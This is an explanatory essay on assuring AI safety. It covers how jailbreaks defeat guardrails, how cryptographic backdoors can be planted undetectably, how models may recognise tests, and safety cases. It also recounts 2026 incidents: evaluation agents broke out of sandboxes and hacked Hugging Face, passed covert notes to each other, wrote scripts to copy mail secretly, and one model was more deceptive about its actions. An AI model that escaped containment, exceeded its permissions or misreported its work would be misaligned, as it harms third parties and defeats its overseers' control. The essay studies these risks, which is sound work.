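The average failure rate is a very poor measure of risk when attackers search for inputs that make a system fail. If one prompt in a trillion makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, ordinary users may never find it, but someone who searches cleverly might find it in an afternoon and share it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

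Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to prove that this problem can never be solved completely. He published his argument in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), an earlier version, sets out the theorems. In its announcement, NIST describes the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

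The formal result is narrower. It adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any program that checks proofs, there is a true statement with no proof that the checker accepts. In Vassilev's proof, that statement is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a large number. If the checker accepted a proof of this, a program shorter than n could search through all possible proofs, find that one and output x, which would contradict the statement.

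The unprovable truth is therefore about the length of computer programs, and it doesn't show whether anyone can recognise the prompt as harmful. Showing that every guardrail lets some harmful prompt through would take a further argument. Without restrictions, that claim is false, because a finite guardrail can block every prompt. Such a guardrail would be useless, so the claim needs a condition on how many harmless prompts a guardrail must allow.

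A stricter guardrail could block everything it cannot prove acceptable. Incompleteness would then make the guardrail refuse some harmless prompts, but would not force it to accept harmful ones. Real systems also limit prompt length, so in principle a finite table could list every possible prompt with its correct verdict. The obstacle for these systems is that the table would be impossibly large. Vassilev also does not give a failure rate, a method for finding bad prompts or an estimate of how hard they are to find.

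NIST's practical advice is sound anyway, because language gives attackers so many ways to disguise a request, such as wrapping it in fiction or drawing a forbidden word with keyboard symbols. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. That could be enough for many uses, but it is less reassuring when a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

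### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly builds the model to approve any application in which a few details have been changed, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell applicants the changes they need for approval, and the model would still perform normally in all the bank's tests.

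"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can add a hidden backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no feasible number of queries will find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve efficiently.

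This result concerns people who can only submit inputs and see outputs. The paper proves a stronger result for two simpler training methods, random Fourier features and one that uses a random neural network with a single hidden layer. With these methods, a trainer who tampers only with the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor even from someone with the training data and every weight in the finished model. The paper doesn't prove this for modern language models, and leaves open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

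Someone also has to plant a backdoor of this kind, so the theorems aren't evidence that honest training produces such backdoors by accident. But they do show that no amount of testing can rule one out in a model from an untrusted supplier.

Undetectable backdoors are a problem for some formal methods too. If a training method normally produces classifiers that tiny changes to an input cannot fool, a backdoored classifier could look identical to one of these but have a weakness near every input. An efficient procedure that reliably certified the sound classifier and rejected the backdoored one would have to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. One alternative is to verify the training process, including the source of its random numbers. Another is to check each output with a gatekeeper, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on the model being free of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues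 also propose adding random noise to inputs, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

A more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), shows a limit on attackers who install a backdoor only by giving the model training examples with corrupted labels. The model must learn the secret rule from those examples, so a defender with access to the model and a similar set of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. The defender needs no more examples than the attacker used.

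This doesn't conflict with the earlier theorems, where the attacker tampers with the weights or the random numbers instead. Kaneko also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part. The result is about recovering the rule behind a backdoor, but a defender may not know that a backdoor exists.

### Systems that recognise a test

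A system might also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. Test cases may contain artificial details that are rare in real work, such as invented company names or a convenient opportunity to cheat. Dalrymple and colleagues say this makes it hard for any empirical method to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a system detects such details and acts to subvert the evaluation.

Recognising a test becomes dangerous when a system behaves differently because of it. Recognition alone isn't misconduct. A driver who knows the examiner is in the car may drive just as carefully the next day.

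Suppose a system recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those, but behaves in the other 10% as it would in use. A thousand tests without a failure then include only about a hundred that show its real behaviour, so the upper bound on its failure rate in use rises from three in a thousand to three in a hundred. If the system recognises every test, the results put no upper bound on that rate.

Even this calculation may be optimistic, because it assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample. Tests of the most dangerous behaviour may be the easiest to recognise. Evaluators won't let a system attack a real power grid, for example, so they have to build a fake one, and they may get details wrong that reveal it is a test.

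Evaluators can make tests more realistic by replaying tasks from actual use, or they can look inside the model for signs that it has noticed the test. If they measure how often it recognises tests, they can adjust the bound as above. But a low measured rate is reassuring only if the measurement works on a system that might hide that it has recognised a test. A sound proof avoids this particular problem because it covers every input its world model allows, whether or not the input looks like a test.

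### How far better empirical methods can go

People who rely on testing can use more than random trials. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that adversarial testing, varied simulations, redundancy and a better understanding of models' internals could give much stronger bounds than exist for today's most capable systems.

Adversarial testing helps by concentrating on the dangerous cases. Suppose every serious failure occurs in a class of situations that makes up one in a thousand cases in ordinary use. Three million failure-free tests within that class would support the same bound on the rate of serious failures as three billion failure-free ordinary tests. To rely on that bound, engineers need good reason to believe that the class contains all the serious failures, and a search by red teams (people who deliberately try to make a system fail) doesn't automatically provide one.

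Redundant safeguards also help a lot if their failures are independent, as with the two detectors in the previous section. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs were probably harder than others.

Independence is also very difficult to establish by testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, yet testers who ran both versions for a century would probably never see them fail together.

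It may be easier to pair a complex system with a very simple backup than to rely on testing alone. Suppose 30,000 tests show that the complex system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and careful analysis of the backup leaves a 1% chance that it contains any fault. Whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most about one in a million. The doubts about the two figures could still be linked, for example if both teams misunderstood the same requirement. But testing alone would take three million tests to support the same figure. This backup is similar to a gatekeeper, and the example shows that tests and proofs can work well together.

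Knowledge of a model's internals might eventually let engineers analyse its parts separately and combine the results, as they do with machines. It might also expose a capacity for deception that the tests had missed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that part-by-part analysis depends on an accurate description of the system, since it leaves out any interactions missing from that description. For a large neural network, researchers would have to work out the description as well as check it.

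The strongest argument for testing is that proofs need it too, because only observation can show whether a world model fits the real system and its surroundings. Safety analyses have a poor record here. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a set of slides on claims that accidents are extremely improbable, describes the expensive analyses behind those claims as "so often wrong".

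Some assumptions are much easier to test than others, though. The pendulum's equation of motion contains quantities such as friction, and a small error in one of them usually makes a small difference to the motion, so engineers can measure these quantities and add a safety margin. In software, by contrast, changing a single input can turn a correct result into a disastrous one. A proof therefore saves much more testing when its remaining assumptions are about physical quantities such as friction than when they are about how people or other software will behave.

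## What has happened under weaker assurance?

Developers release frontier models, the most capable AI models, without formal guarantees. They combine tests with several other safeguards, and the incidents of 2026 give some evidence of how well these measures work.

### What frontier developers rely on

Most frontier developers tie their precautions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had published such policies by 2025. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies generally test their models for dangerous abilities and commit to security measures, limits on deployment and internal accountability.

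Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also apply safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the executives' decisions. These people have to judge what counts as sufficient, whereas aircraft makers must meet a numerical limit.

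OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection. The company trains models to behave well, confines them to sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), monitors what they do and adds further controls when it deploys them. During training it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet count on a model to behave well.

The monitoring is largely automatic. Classifiers check a model's activity as it produces each token, a short piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to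 the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI has also begun to admit outside evaluators, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi that quotes some of the terms, the evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, as far as each assessment needs them. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. The post welcomes the arrangement but argues that it gives less access than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

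### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the main claim might be that a model will not enter outside computers without permission during a training run. The argument might be that the sandbox will contain the model and that, if it doesn't, monitors will catch the escape in time. The evidence could include failed attempts to break out of the sandbox and the number of staged escapes the monitors detected.

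A formal proof can support one of these claims. Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside test results, expert judgement and data from actual use. For example, a proof might show that the network rules allow no connection from the sandbox to the internet, but reviewers would still need evidence that the machines enforce those rules and that no other route exists.

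A proof can also enter at a more abstract level. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and earn rewards for convincing a judge. A developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has come close to an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing its strategy.
- At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
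- Continued training keeps the error rate below a stated limit during use.
- Mistakes at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim is the natural one to support with a theorem, while the others depend much more on how the system is trained and the setting in which people use it. If reviewers give each claim a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. A proof that removed all doubt about the second claim would only lower this maximum to 15%.

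On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

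OpenAI's training safety guidelines borrow some useful practices from other industries. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior reviewer can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover reinforcement learning training, not deployment.

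Such checks depend on staff who feel free to object. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

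A deeper difficulty, according to Lee and colleagues, is that a safety case for AI needs constant updating. Developers discover many of a large neural network's abilities only after training it, and a company that builds on someone else's model may find that it has changed without notice. Any proof in the safety case about the model itself would need the same updating.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

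The best-documented failure of 2026 began in July, in OpenAI's own tests of how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The company had left out some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox and could install software through a shared internal service, but was not supposed to reach the open internet or exchange messages with agents working on other tasks.

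On 8 July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the shared service and got online. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they looked for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

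OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that other layers of protection were missing. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. The evaluations also lacked the instructions, classifiers and automatic reviewers that protect its commercial products. In an August update, OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and internal use, which it considered the highest-risk work. Several layers that might have caught one another's failures were therefore missing for much the same reason: OpenAI treated evaluations differently from its other work.

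People also missed chances to intervene. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an evaluation in which agents were using the shared service to communicate, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy agent activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. (US agencies have since issued voluntary guidance that recommends confirming containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

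Some of these failures had as much to do with priorities as with technology. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two employees warned executives about weak security months before the intrusion. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A company under such pressure might also be less rigorous in a proof, for example by assuming that a component is secure instead of checking it.

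### Would a proof of isolation have helped?

A proof of isolation would have addressed the right property. "Nothing in the sandbox can communicate with the internet" is much easier to state precisely than "the model never does harm", and proving it doesn't require understanding the neural network. Its value would depend on how much of the surrounding system the proof covered.

A correct proof that a sandbox could connect only to the shared service would not have kept the agents offline, because the service had its own internet connection and agents made it pass on their requests. To rule this out, engineers would also have had to verify the service, which was another company's product.

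They could have avoided that work with a more cautious world model. Under the definition of GS AI, the model should, where feasible, err on the side of including too much, so engineers could have assumed that an unverified service might do anything. They could not then have proved the sandbox isolated while the service had an internet connection. The verifier would have reported a path from the sandbox through the service to the internet, even if no one had identified a particular flaw. The engineers would have had to remove the connection, perhaps by copying approved software onto a machine with no outside access.

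Here the failed proof would have been more useful than a successful one with weaker assumptions. A careful security reviewer might have reached the same conclusion with a diagram, though a verifier would be less likely to overlook a path in a network with thousands of connections. Either way, OpenAI would have had to give up some convenience, because some tasks needed web access or new software. It has since given up much of that convenience by training frontier models without live internet access and cutting the whole cluster off from the internet.

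Isolation from the internet would not have stopped the agents from communicating with each other. In May, they began leaving notes in the shared service using the ordinary access OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. A proof that the service enforced its access rules would have remained valid. To prevent the notes, engineers would also have had to require, for example, that nothing one agent does can change what an agent on another task sees. They might not have thought of this requirement before the notes appeared.

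In its technical report, OpenAI draws the related lesson that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once" (an invariant is a property that should always hold). Production systems change quickly, and several harmless-looking changes can together create a security gap. Engineers would have to recheck a proof of isolation after every relevant change, which is practical only if the check is mostly automatic.

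### Open routes and unwanted actions

Anthropic identified three cases in which its Claude models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* distinguishes incidents in which models broke through isolation from those in which configuration errors left a route to the internet open while the models' instructions described the setting as a simulation. Anthropic's cases were of the second kind, and its staff had wrongly believed the environment was closed.

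A proof based on the intended design would have repeated the mistake. It would have correctly shown that the planned environment was isolated, and might have made the staff more confident in the real one. A program that checked the actual network settings before each evaluation would have had a good chance of finding the open route, as would a simple test that tried to contact an outside address. In OpenAI's case, that test would probably have found no open route, because the route opened only after agents had exploited unknown flaws.

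In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes, an agent in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. It ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI's August targets allow about an hour between the first sign of a serious problem and a pause. A proof covering every permitted kind of network traffic might have revealed the gap in advance, but one limited to the kinds that engineers regarded as internet access could have missed it.

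Isolation helps less when an agent needs outside access to do its job. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in November, in which an agent wrote scripts that would have covertly copied outgoing mail to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never used the scripts, and OpenAI isn't sure why it wrote them. A gatekeeper could enforce a narrow rule, such as allowing mail only to recipients the user has approved, but it could not check whether the messages sent to them were honest or wise.

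An October experiment by Trajectory Labs, an outside research company, raises the same problem. Its agents had internet access and were told to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. About 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark that the problems supposedly came from. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account in Russian, adds that some agents reached the live site again after the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. If the account is right, a verified network boundary around the local copy would have stopped the later visits but not the earlier ones, because the researchers had deliberately given the agents access at that stage.

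### What tests and pauses have achieved

The same year also provides evidence for empirical methods. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests compared it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was more deceptive about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, another post on thezvi, quotes this explanation from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI could see that the model had got worse without having a formal definition of honesty, and it's not clear that anyone could have written one good enough for a proof.

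OpenAI has also stopped work when it doubted its safeguards. In August, it paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It paused training of its most capable models again after the September escape. These decisions caused substantial costs and delays, so the company's commitments constrained it to some degree even without a proof.

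Better monitoring might have prevented the worst of the July intrusion. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favourable, because by late August the company knew what to look for. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, which they did not do in June.

In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial product could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If an agent originally had a 1% chance of doing this in each run, a hundredfold reduction would lower that to one in 10,000. That is a large improvement for a few hundred evaluations, but a company would still expect about 100 compromises in a million runs.

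The damage so far has been limited. The July agents were after test answers and did not intend harm. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Hugging Face still needed two weeks of work to deal with the consequences, according to California's November lawsuit against OpenAI. No public account of these incidents describes deaths or lasting damage to essential services.

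### Estimating rare catastrophes from this record

A year of incidents without a catastrophe puts some limit on how often incidents turn catastrophic, but that limit depends heavily on what counts as an incident. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's internal investigation found at least 80 cases in which agents acted outside their limits. OpenAI rejects the allegations as presented. If 80 such cases were independent and none was catastrophic, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the chance that a case becomes catastrophic.

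*AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If there were 30,000, counting them all would lower the bound almost 400-fold, to one in 10,000. But most of these episodes may have been too minor to become catastrophic, in which case including them lowers the bound without making anyone safer. The episodes also aren't independent, because agents running the same model shared discoveries and copied each other's methods.

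The record is also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published an analysis of the July intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June. Incidents that nobody noticed aren't counted, and a model that recognises when people are watching could make them harder to find.

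Even a complete record would describe models and safeguards that are already changing. More capable models may cause worse harm once they escape. Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, warns that similar losses of control could easily occur in financial markets. But the July agents ran without protections that OpenAI now requires, so their behaviour may overstate the risk from later systems. The record can't show which effect is larger.

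A proof of isolation would hold however capable the model became, so it would not need this kind of extrapolation for the routes it covered. Its assumptions would still need evidence. A regulator would again have to look at past cases to judge how often people wrongly believe an environment is isolated, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic made this mistake more than once.

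## What would a formal guarantee establish?

A proof that a sandbox is isolated gives a yes-or-no result. When a system acts in the physical world, chance usually plays a part, and the most engineers can hope to prove is a limit on the probability of a violation. Such a guarantee has this form:

For every model m in M: P_m(the system violates φ within H steps) ≤ δ

Here φ is the safety specification, M is a set of world models, H is the number of steps the guarantee covers, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. P_m is the probability assuming model m is correct. Whichever model in M is correct, the system has at most a δ chance of violating the specification within H steps. A proof of isolation is the special case where δ is zero.

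The guarantee does not limit the risk after step H, from kinds of harm that φ omits, or in a world that no model in M describes. It may also depend on the starting conditions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a research programme at ARIA, Dalrymple (2024) describes the typical result as conditional: if A is true of part of the system at one time, the probability of B at a later time lies within a stated range. In the pendulum proof, A was that the pendulum started in a permitted position.

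### Why the guarantee covers a set of models

A single model would be enough if engineers knew all its probabilities exactly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers often have to estimate the probabilities from data, and the estimates may be wrong. Verification results are often highly sensitive to such errors, according to *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023). For example, if the true chance of failure per step is 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the risk over 1,000 steps is about 3% instead of 1%.

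Engineers can replace each probability they are unsure of with a range. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes how PRISM, a widely used model checker, accepts a probability given as a range from 0.85 to 0.95 and calculates the best and worst results over all the values in it. If a robot has to make ten moves in a row, each with a chance of success in that range, its chance of completing them all is between about 20% and 60%, so engineers can guarantee only about 20%.

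M represents Knightian uncertainty by including the possibilities without assigning them probabilities, so a low risk under one can't offset a high risk under another. Suppose engineers have two theories of how a grid responds to a heat wave, one implying a 0.1% risk of overload and the other 5%. If they give the first theory a 90% probability, the average risk is 0.59%, which meets a limit of 1%. If nobody can justify the 90%, both theories belong in M, and the guarantee fails because 5% exceeds the limit.

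Assuming the worst case can be too pessimistic, since someone can nearly always think of a theory that predicts disaster. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise that uses the evidence. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of which is correct. The majority could outvote the member who is right, so it is safer to adopt the committee's highest estimate of harm, which is never lower than the correct one. But some theories fit the data better than others. To find one that is both plausible and alarming, they multiply each theory's probability given the data by the probability of harm it predicts, and use the theory with the highest product.

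For the heat wave, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the products are 0.09% and 0.5%. The alarming theory has the larger product, so it sets the bound at 5%. If more data reduced its probability to 1%, the products would be about 0.1% and 0.05%, and the bound would fall to 0.1%. If the alarming theory were true, that bound would be fifty times too low.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound is eventually high enough if the observations are independent samples from a fixed source and the true theory started with nonzero probability. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed. For less regular data, their bounds hold only with some probability, and raising that probability generally makes them looser.

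Suilen and colleagues treat the worst case as a game in which the system chooses actions and an imagined opponent, "nature", chooses the most damaging probabilities that the set allows. The result depends on whether nature must keep the same probabilities throughout. Suppose an overload happens only if demand rises in one hour and falls in the next, and the chance of a rise is between 10% and 90%. If that chance is the same in both hours, the risk of an overload is at most 25%. If it can change, nature can choose 90% for the first hour and 10% for the second, so the risk can reach 81%.

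Allowing changes is the safer assumption when people are involved, because they may respond to what the system does. It is also the natural reading of Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, in which the world model returns a separate set of probability distributions for each state and action.

Whether a range of probabilities includes zero can also matter. If a generator has at least a 1% chance of starting at each attempt, someone who keeps trying will almost certainly start it eventually, but if the chance is between 0 and 5%, it may never start. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that ordinary methods still work when no range includes both zero and positive values. Otherwise, verification becomes more like a game and needs specially designed tools.

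A larger M is more likely to include the real world but makes the guarantee harder to prove. If M contained every conceivable world, no battery controller could be proved safe, because in some of those worlds the battery explodes whatever the controller does.

### A worked example: the grid battery

In an invented example, an AI system controls a battery on a local electricity grid and decides once a minute how fast to charge or discharge it. The regulator requires the chance of overload to be at most 1% over 1,000 steps, or nearly 17 hours. A verifier has shown that, under the worst model in M, the chance of overload is two in a million per step.

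The chance of at least one overload in 1,000 steps is then at most 1 − (1 − 0.000002)^1,000, or about 0.2%, so the controller passes easily relative to M.

The world model M may be wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification relative to M. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, we should then expect the system to meet the specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

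If ε is one in 100,000, the chance that the model is right at all 1,000 steps is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000, or about 99%, so the chance that it is wrong at least once is about 1%. If we count any such error as a violation and add the 0.2%, the total is about 1.2%, and the guarantee fails. Over 800 steps, the two parts are about 0.8% and 0.16%, which total about 0.96%, and the guarantee passes.

Most of this risk comes from the model, so a better proof would barely help. Even a proof that overloads were impossible under M would leave a risk of almost 1% over 1,000 steps, whereas halving ε would reduce the total to about 0.7%.

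Counting every model error as a violation is pessimistic. If only one error in ten led to an overload, the total risk over 1,000 steps would be about 0.3%, but the engineers would need evidence for that ratio. The rule also assumes that the chance of an error stays below ε at each step, whatever happened earlier. Where that is doubtful, engineers can use n × ε as an upper limit on the chance of any model error. This limit holds however the errors are related, and here it gives almost the same answer.

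The figure for ε needs evidence too. By the rule of three, an operator relying only on observations would need 300,000 steps without a model error to support an ε of one in 100,000. But 300 clean runs of 800 steps, or 240,000 steps, would support the 1% limit without a model or proof. The proof therefore saves testing only if engineers have other evidence for the model or can reuse the model for many controllers and requirements.

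Cutting the deployment to 800 steps gets the controller under the limit, but the grid still needs a battery the next day. If the operator restarts the controller each time a deployment ends, the bound on total risk reaches about 9% after ten deployments and 99.8% after a year. The real risk may be far lower, but a bound that high guarantees almost nothing. To keep the bound below 1% for the whole year, the combined risk per step would have to be about 600 times smaller.

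Dalrymple and colleagues recommend limited deployments partly because shorter horizons are easier to verify. For the total risk to fall, something useful has to happen between deployments, such as engineers comparing the model with the latest data and correcting it.

### Three scales of strength

Two guarantees with the same δ can have very different support. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded. At level 0, the component is missing. The table shows the most important of the other levels.

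| Component | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| World model | 3 | Probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| World model | 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| World model | 5 | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |
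| Specification | 2 | Natural language that an opaque AI system interprets |
| Specification | 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties |
| Specification | 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| Specification | 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 1–5 | Various kinds of testing |
| Verifier | 6–7 | Methods that would cover every possible input if they ran forever |
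| Verifier | 8 | Such a method, with a figure for how much it has not yet covered |
| Verifier | 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| Verifier | 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Not every project should aim for the top of each scale. Level 5 for world models suits a claim such as "this program always returns a sorted list", which doesn't depend on the program's surroundings. The battery controller could never reach that level. Engineers can mix levels, using a strong model for the machinery and a weaker one for the people around it.

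Most of the near-term proposals, such as a limit on a battery's load, use specifications at level 3. At level 4, a proof that a robot never hits a person would depend on a neural network to recognise people. Higher levels require definitions of much broader ideas, such as harm. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. Someone then has to choose the default and put a value on each outcome.

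In an example from ARIA's original plan, Dalrymple would limit the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This comparison with inaction is easier to define, but a medical system could withhold an effective treatment without violating the limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues think only verifiers at level 8 or above can give strong guarantees, because the inequality requires an upper bound on the probability of failure after a finite run. Suppose a level 8 verifier stops without finding any failures, and the cases it hasn't checked have a total probability of 0.3%. The chance of failure is then at most 0.3%. If a level 6 or 7 verifier had checked the same cases, nobody could tell whether the remaining risk was 0.3% or 30%.

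In the paper's formal definition, a verifier returns a set of possible values for how well the system does, which can become more accurate with more computing time. For the battery, it might first place the chance of overload between 0 and 5%, and later between 0.1% and 0.4%. The controller qualifies once the whole range is below 1%. (The formula in the paper's footnote appears to be the wrong way round, since it makes the set grow over time.)

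ARIA's original plan was less strict and accepted some methods at level 7. It also allowed an AI system to submit a record of a randomised calculation instead of a proof. Dalrymple proposed that the checker confirm that the random numbers came from a public source, because otherwise an untrustworthy system could repeat the calculation a thousand times and submit the most favourable result.

### From proposal to action

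In use, the AI system first proposes an action, such as charging the battery at four megawatts for the next minute. It may also supply a proof that the action is safe.

The gatekeeper then either checks the proof or calculates for itself the highest chance of an overload across M, and lets the action through only if that risk is low enough. Its threshold for each action has to be much stricter than δ. If it allowed every action a 1% chance of overload, the chance of at least one overload could reach 63% after a hundred actions.

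Checking actions as they arise can be much easier than checking every possible case before release, though the gatekeeper has to finish each check before the action is due. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail for arbitrary programs can block all the dangerous ones without also blocking some safe ones, so a cautious gatekeeper will refuse some safe actions.

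However, refusing an action isn't always safe. If the battery is charging too fast, blocking an order to slow down could cause an overload. The system therefore needs a backup controller to take over when the main controller's proposals fail the check. In Dalrymple's plan, the backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. For the battery, it might bring the power down to zero at a safe rate.

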